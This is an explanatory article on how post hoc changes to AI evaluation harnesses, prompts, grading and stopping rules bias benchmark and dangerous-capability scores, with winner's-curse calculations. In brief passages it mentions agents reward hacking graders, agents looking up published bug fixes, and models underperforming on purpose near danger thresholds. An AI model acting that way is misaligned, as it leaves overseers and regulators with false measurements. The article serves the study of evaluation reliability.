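# Changing AI evaluation harnesses, prompts and grading after seeing results

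## How an AI evaluation produces a score, and what can be changed afterwards

An AI evaluation is a test in which software gives a model a set of tasks, records what the model does, grades the results and combines the grades into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release models, and customers and regulators use them to compare systems or to decide how closely to watch one. The score depends on the model, but also on the software, instructions, grading rules and task list, which people choose and often adjust after seeing the first results. These adjustments, called post hoc changes, can bias the score even if each one is sensible and nobody means to mislead.

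The evaluation harness is the software that runs the test. It contains the scaffold, which turns a model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions instead of answering once. The scaffold consists of prompts, tools, an action loop and some way of handling memory. Sources use these terms differently. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) applies "agent harness" to the whole layer between a model and its environment. Research on "harness effects" is therefore often about scaffolds and has little to do with grading.

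### One task from start to score

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, maintains a harness called Inspect. The Inspect *Tutorial* includes a hacking exercise short enough to follow from end to end. In this capture-the-flag task, the agent has to find a string of text, the flag, hidden on a Linux machine.

The model receives a system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, and then the task text, which describes the challenge. The harness copies any files the task needs into a sealed-off container. Here the system prompt describes the model as a capture-the-flag player, gives the format of a flag, and instructs the model to explore the system and submit what it finds. Another tester might reasonably have added advice on planning or left out the flag's format.

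Testers make different choices even on much simpler material. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. They used different instructions and different default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). The default was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the last. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on a single model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about the same spread as it got from repeating one set-up. The choice of wording may therefore matter little on short questions with a modern model.

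The agent in the exercise can run shell commands and Python code. It works in a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the output. Code written by the testers determines how much of a long output the model sees, what happens after a failed command and when the loop ends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as harness decisions, along with how the model's text is parsed and how earlier work is summarized when the record grows too long. The exercise allows three submissions and stops after 30 messages. Testers can also cap the time, the cost or the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The limit of 30 messages is arbitrary, but an agent that needs one more fails.

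The scaffold's effect on results varies considerably. Zhang and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. By contrast, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that on 400 spreadsheet tasks, switching between three coding scaffolds changed the outcome of 4.6 to 5.4% of tasks, while rerunning the same scaffold changed 3.8 to 5.8%.

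After the agent submits an answer, a grader, which can be test code, a person or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. In the exercise, the grader is a line of code that passes any answer containing the flag. It accepts an answer that puts the flag in a sentence, but it would also accept a list of guesses that included the flag. An exact-match rule would reject both. For answers that plain text matching handles badly, Inspect offers a language model as the grader. Unless the tester chooses another model, the model under test grades its own work.

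The harness stores the model's outputs, so a tester who dislikes a grading rule can rescore them under a new one without running the model again. Changing the prompt, the tools or the limits requires a rerun.

Some runs crash, and someone has to decide whether to count them. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's settings let the tester choose which tasks to run, how often to retry after an error, and whether to score a run that ended in one. A rule that decides which tasks or runs enter the score is a task filter. Filters can have mundane causes. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models.

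The last step is averaging the results, and testers can also change the score here without any change in the agent's performance. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at every task, and the testers run each task three times. The plain average is 75%. If a task counts only when all three attempts succeed, the score is about 42%, an example that Anthropic works through. If one success in three is enough, the score is about 98%.

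### Time horizon

One widely quoted measure uses a fitted curve instead of an average. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, using expert estimates for the remaining tasks. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply the curve falls. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

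A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software work, and METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. The same note gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models that can do most of the tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

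The curve fitting can also be revised without running the agents again. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in the fitting had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists identified the problem with such choices before AI testers had to. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a study leaves open, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. In about 30 articles they reviewed, some researchers dropped the fastest 2.5% of reaction times as suspiciously short, while others dropped anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these cutoffs is necessarily incorrect, so a researcher can defend whichever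 one gives the hoped-for result.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed how flexible analysis can produce a false result. They ran an experiment on 20 students and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates. The data were genuine and the test was standard, with an adjustment for the age of each student's father. In their simulations, combining four common freedoms in collecting and analysing data raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to 61%. Running many analyses and reporting the ones that reach statistical significance later became known as p-hacking, a term they date their own use of to 2014 (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018).

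P-hacking sounds like cheating. Simmons and colleagues had already denied that malice was the cause, blaming ambiguity and the wish for a result, but Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, thought that the vocabulary still misled people. A researcher who knows that she ran only one analysis will conclude that the criticism is about somebody else. Their paper separates four procedures. Write y for the data, T for the test and φ for all the choices about exclusions, coding and so on:

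- T(y): there is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- T(y; φ): there are many possible tests, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

The fourth case is fishing. Gelman and Loken claim that researchers mostly do the third but think they are being accused of the fourth. In the third case, researchers report a single analysis, but they chose it based on the data, and different data would have led them to different analyses. These possible analyses are the forking paths. One of their examples is a study by Petersen and colleagues of men's arm circumference and their views on redistribution. Two survey questions turned out to be unreliable among the American subjects, and the effect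 became significant once the researchers removed those questions. Gelman and Loken allow that this decision may make perfect sense, but it still depended on the data.

Dropping two broken tasks from a benchmark is very close to dropping two unreliable questions from a survey. In the hacking exercise, suppose a model scores lower than its testers expected. They read the failed runs, notice that several agents ran out of messages when they were nearly done, raise the message limit from 30 to 60 and run everything again. They have a good reason for the change and a single final score. But if the first score had pleased them, they would not have read the failures and the limit would still be 30. In effect, they check the limit only when the score is disappointing, which tends to push scores up. The higher limit may well be better, but it makes a comparison with a rival model that ran under the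 old limit unfair.

Gelman and Loken note that the problem is small when real differences are large and measurement is precise, which also applies to AI evaluations. Forking paths could plausibly explain a two-point lead, but they are unlikely to explain a jump from 10% to 80% on a large benchmark.

Researchers have more choices to make in AI testing than in most psychology, and they can try the alternatives quickly and cheaply. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that recruiting human subjects costs enough to discourage endless variation, whereas running another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, lists 29 researcher degrees of freedom, or choices that could have been made differently, for a single study of safety benchmarks. Varying three of them produced 18 versions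 of the analysis, and varying nine produced 384.

By 2024 machine-learning researchers had catalogued questionable practices in their own field, in three main families. Contamination is any leak of test material into a model's training or design. Cherrypicking is choosing among runs and settings to make one's own system look good. Misreporting is giving a misleading account of what happened, such as reporting a single run without error bars. Post hoc changes belong mostly under cherrypicking, where "hacking" means selecting a setting after seeing results. Prompt hacking and harness hacking are two forms, and a third, subset hacking, is searching for a portion of the benchmark on which one's own system wins. Cherrypicking also includes "nerfing", which means tuning a rival's system less carefully. A fourth group, the amplifiers, makes the other practices worse, and includes using a benchmark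 known to be full of errors. The catalogue does not establish how often these practices occur.

### Which way the pressure runs

A developer wants a high score on a benchmark that customers read. On a dangerous-capability test, such as one for whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, the convenient result is a score below a threshold. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) notes that crossing such thresholds can bring extra scrutiny, mandatory evaluations or restrictions on deployment. It discusses these consequences in connection with models that underperform on purpose, but they apply to the developer too. A low score can also arise innocently, since a weak prompt, a missing tool or a short time limit is enough to produce one. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that a model can do. On a safety test that counts violations,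 the developer wants a low count, which can also depend heavily on the set-up. Gertler and colleagues relay OpenAI's preliminary finding, specific to one evaluation, that its models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their task can fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt.

The pressure to get a particular score probably affects what people check more than which settings they choose. A team hoping for a high score reads the failures and finds bugs that lowered it. A team hoping for a low score has more reason to read the successes, looking for leaked answers and lucky guesses. On a safety test, a team hoping for few violations rechecks the ones that were flagged. Every correction may be right, but the errors in the results the team didn't check still affect the score.

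*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest when developers assess their own models, including pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further, claiming that developers scope evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch. Both arguments rest on motive, which does not show that any given score is wrong. Developers can also have competing motives, since they can gain from a reputation for alarmingly capable models.

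### Seeing results before the harness is final

A developer has its model before anyone else does and usually runs the harness too, so it sees the first scores while the harness is still unfinished. Some changes to the harness are unavoidable, because new models break old software. Outside evaluators also make many adjustments, as METR's account of its own work shows. Its staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and tweak it to remove spurious failures. They then move to a separate test set, with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. Keeping the sets separate guards against tuning the scaffold to the tasks used for the score. Even then, METR restarts runs when infrastructure breaks, repairs faulty tasks, and rescores runs in which reviewers find reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the grader without doing the work.

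Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After the fixes, and with a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. The complaint about rounding is hard to dispute, but the 95% figure combines the effects of the grading fixes and the new scaffold, so outsiders can't tell from it how much each contributed.

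Anthropic chose to disclose that history, but the "95%" would have looked the same in a table of results if it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues observe that published scores normally come with the model's name but no description of the rest of the pipeline. Gaps are common even in careful work. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the paper introducing SWE-bench gave no random seed, no evaluation date and no explicit temperature. Fuller disclosure of the final set-up would help others repeat the test, but it would not reveal the versions that the testers tried and dropped. Vaccaro describes a researcher who went through fifteen prompts before settling on one. She writes that this need not be misconduct, but a reader who sees only the fifteenth prompt cannot tell whether the researcher chose it because it was clearer or because it gave the expected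 answer.

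## How choosing among versions of a test biases the result

When a tester tries several versions of a harness and reports the highest score, that score is too high on average, even if every version is sound and none is better than the others. Each score is partly luck, and the highest of several has usually been raised by it. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Its size depends on how noisy each score is, how many versions the tester compares and how correlated the random errors in their scores are.

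### The best of k versions

Suppose that k versions would all give the same score μ if a tester could run them on an endless supply of tasks. On a real benchmark, each score has a random error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two versions have correlation r. The score of version i is then

X_i = μ + s√r · C + s√(1−r) · Z_i

Here C is luck that all the versions share and Z_i is luck that belongs to version i alone. All of them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since C is the same for every version, the version with the highest score is the one with the highest Z_i. C averages zero, so the expected excess of the best score over μ is

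s × √(1−r) × m_k

where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a shorter form of the same formula, with a single term for the noise.

On 100 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, s is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same numbers to explain why a lead of 52 to 50 on 100 questions means very little. The expected excess, in percentage points, is:

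| Versions tried | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The best of ten independent versions therefore scores about 57.7% when the true score is 50%. When r is 0.8, it scores about 53.4%. Three versions already produce more than half the excess that ten do. A larger benchmark reduces the excess only slowly, because s falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the excess takes four times as many tasks.

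### Versions that share the same tasks

Versions of a harness normally run on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every version scores higher, and that shared luck is part of C. Z_i covers the variation from one run to the next and any accidental fit between a version and these particular tasks, such as a prompt whose worked example happens to resemble three of them. The correlation r is the share of the error variance that the versions have in common. It is close to 1 when a tester rescores stored outputs under slightly different grading rules, because the versions then share the run-to-run variation too. It is lower when the tester reruns an agent that behaves differently each time.

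Wang's measurements give a rough idea of r for reruns. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variance of the difference between two similar scores is usually about the same as the variance of one score. Since the variance of the difference is 2s²(1−r), this implies an r of about 0.5. Those pairs were different models, but r may not be much higher for reruns of the same model, because most of the noise in the comparisons usually came from models answering the same question differently on different attempts, which also happens between reruns.

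The value of r also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed list of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). If a developer claims only benchmark accuracy, the difficulty of the listed questions is no longer a source of error, so both s and r fall. The excess from picking the best run stays about the same, because it depends only on the luck that versions don't share. However, if a prompt happens to suit the listed questions, the resulting gain counts as real performance for benchmark accuracy but as luck for generalized accuracy.

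The winner's curse on actual leaderboards is smaller than the formula gives for equally good, independent competitors. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied selection among leaderboard entries, each a model with its scaffold, rather than among versions of one harness. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, it estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. For 173 equally good, independent entries, the formula would give nearly 5 points. The estimate is lower because few entries are good enough to compete for first place, and those that are tend to solve the same tasks. Still, of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's top score during 2025, seven were smaller than 0.9 points.

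### Falling below a danger threshold

Choosing the lowest score also biases the result. The lowest score among k equally good versions is, on average, s × √(1−r) × m_k below the true rate. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of 100 hacking tasks, and its new model has a true success rate of 53%. A single test chosen in advance would give a score below 50% about a quarter of the time. If the developer tries ten defensible versions with r at 0.8, the lowest score averages 49.6%, and the chance that at least one score is below 50% is about half. The developer could reasonably defend whichever version it reported, whether that version had a tighter time limit to control costs or a stricter rule for what counts as a solution.

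This example is hypothetical and depends on the model being close to the threshold. A model that truly solves 80% of the tasks would still score far above it. But real differences between versions can make the problem worse, because a weak scaffold both adds noise and lowers performance.

A tester may get a low score without searching for a version of the test that produces one. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, with about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks. Some published scores, each from a single default prompt, fell at the bottom of the range that plausible prompts produced, and a few fell well below it. Most models, though, had published scores above the median for their prompts. The study shows that an ordinary default prompt can give an unusually low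 or high score, though it did not cover dangerous capabilities.

### Stopping when the score looks right

So far the tester has had several scores to choose from. The bias also arises when the tester reports the only analysis she considers finished, as in Gelman and Loken's forking paths. Take the same 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, and suppose the tester expects a score of at least 50%. She follows a simple routine:

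- She runs the harness. If the score is 50% or more, she reports it.
- If the score is lower, she looks for a problem, changes something and runs the harness again.
- She stops at the first score of 50% or more, or after the fifth run, and reports the last score.

If none of her changes makes any real difference, she reports her first run half the time and needs only about two runs on average. Yet her reported score averages 53.7% if the runs are independent, 52.0% if r is 0.5 and 50.8% if r is 0.8. Even if she allows herself just one rerun and reports it whatever the score, the average is 52.0% for independent runs. These averages are too high because she reruns the test only when her first score is unlucky.

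The bias remains even if some of her changes fix real bugs, because she looks for errors only when the score is low. On a danger test where she expects a low score, she looks for errors only when the score is high, and the first figure becomes 46.3%. The bias can also occur when she doesn't want a particular result. If the previous model scored 55% and she investigates anything below 50% or above 60%, she will pull the new score towards 55%, whether or not the new model is that good.

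In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded this kind of behaviour step by step in AI agents analysing survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The researchers gave each agent a short statement of belief, for or against immigration, and told them all to use their best statistical judgment. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report.

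Two agents with opposite beliefs about immigration found nearly the same small negative effect in a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Across all the agents, the gap between the two camps was near zero in the first round, grew over later rounds, and grew again when the agents picked a result to report. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, a gap about 40% as large remained.

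Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. The agents were analysing surveys and had explicit opinions to defend, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI testing. But testers follow the same pattern when they accept a score they expected and keep working on one they didn't expect.

### Noise and real improvement

Some changes to a harness do make an agent better. A scaffold that lets an agent recover from a failed command raises its true success rate, so part of the higher score will persist on new tasks. The formula extends to this case if the versions' true rates have standard deviation d, the unshared noise has standard deviation u = s√(1−r), and both are roughly normal. The best score then exceeds the average version's true rate by m_k × √(d² + u²). A share d²/(d² + u²) of that gain is real, and the rest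 comes from noise.

Suppose ten scaffolds have s at 5 points and r at 0.8, so that u is about 2.2 points, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best score will be about 7.1 points above the average scaffold's true rate, of which about 5.4 points is real improvement and 1.7 is bias. The bias is smaller than the 3.4 points for equally good scaffolds because true differences now help determine which scaffold scores highest.

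Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide data for estimating the two parts in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used automatic tuners to produce shortlists of prompts and similar settings for eleven open-weight models answering maths and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The best candidate's score on the evaluation questions was 1.01 to 3.06 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the tuner. Much of this gap may be the best prompt's real advantage over the typical one rather than bias, because the reference is an average over the whole shortlist with nearly equal weights.

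A second method in the same comparison was to choose the candidate prompt on half the questions, score it on the other half, and average the results over ten such splits. Its scores were 0.08 to 2.25 points above the reference. The two methods differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and tuner, which is a rough estimate of how much selecting on noise raised the first method's scores. The estimate may be slightly too high, because choosing on half the questions sometimes yields a worse prompt.

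Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only the variant they preferred. To test how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

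Arena had a stronger case against the paper's simulation, which put the gain from private testing at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation mixed true differences between variants with random error, and that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It argued that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. When Arena simulated identical submissions, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Messing independently projected about 10 points for 27 variants with a similar number of votes, so the part due to luck is probably nearer 10 points than 100. Arena also noted that the bias fades as new votes come in after release. On a fixed benchmark, the bias remains unless somebody tests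 the chosen version again on new tasks.

A real improvement can still make a comparison unfair, as the higher message limit did in the hacking exercise. The embedding model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave it its best prompts and left the other five models on their defaults. A fair ranking requires comparable effort on every model. The score from the best scaffold is still the relevant one for measuring the most a model can do, once the tester has removed the effect of luck.

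### What error bars leave out

The usual 95% error bar, which extends about two standard errors on either side of a score, describes how much the score of one version, fixed in advance, would vary with a different draw of tasks. If a tester reports the best of ten independent versions, the bar's lower end is at or below the true score only if none of the ten scores is more than about two standard errors too high. Each score has a 97.5% chance of meeting that condition, so the chance that all ten do is 0.975 to the tenth power, or about 78%. The nine discarded runs don't widen the bar, because it is calculated only from the best version's results. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that no standard error calculated for a single model on a leaderboard can capture the effect of sorting.

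Error bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of harness, even when the tester has tried only one. Another reasonable prompt or grader might give a different score, and adding tasks doesn't average that difference away. Messing used Chatbot Arena matches to study the effect of replacing human voters with language models. The target was the average result over three judge models and five prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around one judge's result.

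This also affects how much a developer can gain by choosing the best of several variants. Messing projects that at 3,464 votes per model (the median when a model joins the leaderboard), the best of 27 variants would gain 41 points under a single judge model and prompt, about four times the gain under human voting.

Some published intervals are narrower still. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, bases its error bars on repeated runs of the same tasks, so they leave out variation from the choice of tasks as well as from the harness. Messing reanalysed 17 models that had run under six harnesses. The effect of the harness differed between models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, but once the intervals included variation across tasks and harnesses, they overlapped for all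 16.

The harness matters much less on some tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Messing found that prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. By contrast, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in model, system prompt, question content and treatment of outliers, among other things. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

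## Changes to prompts, scaffolds and run limits

Before grading starts, testers can change the wording of a model's instructions, the worked examples in its prompt, its tools, the way errors and long histories are handled, the token budget and the stopping rule. Some of these settings barely affect the score, while others determine whether a model can finish a task at all. Testers then rerun the model, so random variation between runs also affects the new score.

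### What each setting does

Prompt wording probably affects scores less for recent models on short questions, such as the models Epoch AI tested on GPQA-Diamond, than for small or specialized models. In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's tests of embedding models, the standard deviation across prompts was typically 2 to 6% of the average score, but it reached 30 to 45% for some combinations of task and model.

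Worked examples show a model what a good answer looks like, but they can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that the official example-based agent for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads examples that overlap with the test set. In the paper's own trial on 15 tasks, adding examples widened Claude Sonnet's lead over Claude Haiku from one task to three. However, Sonnet solved two more tasks when one of its configurations was rerun unchanged, so the wider lead may be noise.

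Extra tools can raise or lower an agent's score. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on undisclosed harnesses, cite a company whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2. They also cite a search tool that added about two points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Tools have the largest effect when they give access to the answer. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access fetched the published bug fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked network access.

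A long attempt can produce more text than fits in the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. When that happens, Claude Code and OpenCode, two widely used coding scaffolds, summarize the older text. The simpler mini-SWE-agent does not, so the attempt ends. With mini-SWE-agent, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at hard tasks ended this way, although the model also failed most of those tasks with the other scaffolds.

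A cap on the length of each response probably lowered the same model's score more. On a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. 34 of its attempts ended when a response hit the cap, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code avoids this by prompting the model to continue. When the researchers raised OpenCode's cap on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests that the cap contributed to the lower score, but the increase was not statistically significant.

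Retries mainly protect the score from faults outside the model. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned so many errors that scores fell substantially, even with up to three retries per question.

The token budget can greatly affect results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a tight budget cuts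 off the longest tasks first.

The stopping rule determines how many chances an agent gets and whether it is told when it has succeeded. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave three models five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. When a model had to choose its own best attempt, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. When the researchers used the benchmark's tests to pick a successful attempt, the score rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. Letting an agent resubmit until the grader accepts its answer produces much of this second gain, but the published score may look like an ordinary success rate.

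### Comparisons of whole scaffolds

Testers often replace the whole scaffold at once, as Anthropic did in its CORE-Bench rerun. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between similarly capable models. They cite Epoch AI results in which SWE-bench Verified scores differed between scaffolds by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 scored 58.6% under SWE-agent, an academic scaffold, and 72 to 75% under one from its developer, xAI. On a smaller version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under SWE-agent and 34% under a general-purpose scaffold. Different teams built these scaffolds with different amounts of effort, so these figures don't show which component caused the differences.

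In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 attempt 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice under each of three harnesses. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. An improved version compressed the history, simplified the tools and added retries. The full version also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Going from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5. Within any one harness, the gap between the best and worst model was only 2.5 to 5 points.

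The experiment shows that good engineering can add around ten points, but it is weaker evidence that harnesses matter more than models. The researchers chose the three models because their coding scores were nearly equal, and designed the harnesses to differ. They also count six cases where a pair of models swapped rank, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

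The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, compared scaffolds on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. It normally tests every model under Terminus-2, which gives the agent a command line and no specialized tools. To check this set-up, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models under Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these scores beside the developers' figures:

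| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

The two smaller GPT models gained 12 to 15 points from Codex, far more than noise would explain on 731 tasks. The choice of scaffold also changes which company leads. Under Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 is 6.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but in the developers' own figures GPT-5.4 is 4.3 points ahead. A tester could defend either comparison, since one uses the same scaffold for every model and the other lets each developer choose its own.

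Even under Codex, CAIS's scores were 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. A score near 50% on this many tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so noise could explain much of the gap. CAIS had found in its first large runs that agents could look up existing fixes, so it hid each project's version history and blocked GitHub. A run without those safeguards could score higher.

METR had a chance to compare two complete platforms when it moved from Vivaria, its in-house harness, to Inspect. METR estimated the 50% time horizons of five models on the same tasks under both:

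| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

For each model, METR then ran a paired t-test, which compares success rates task by task to remove the effect of differences in difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. Two significant results in five tests would be unusual by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by the most minutes, but the difference in its success rates was not significant. Small changes in success on long tasks can change a horizon by a large amount. When METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on its newer, larger set of tasks, the two platforms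 gave nearly the same horizons. For o3, they were 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

METR also checked whether its simple scaffolds limit models' performance. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well under Claude Code, a commercial scaffold, and ReAct, a basic loop of actions and observations. GPT-5 did no better under Codex, another commercial scaffold, than under Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and rates them. The METR researcher looked for technical faults on tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done much worse, and rescored some of those runs. This check could only help the commercial scaffolds, which makes their lack of a clear advantage more convincing. The researcher also raised the token budget for Opus under Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and its horizon barely changed.

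*What Does a Harness Buy?* found similarly small effects when it ran seven models under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged harness. Switching the model changed 26%. On the larger set, the data showed that eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode lost 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

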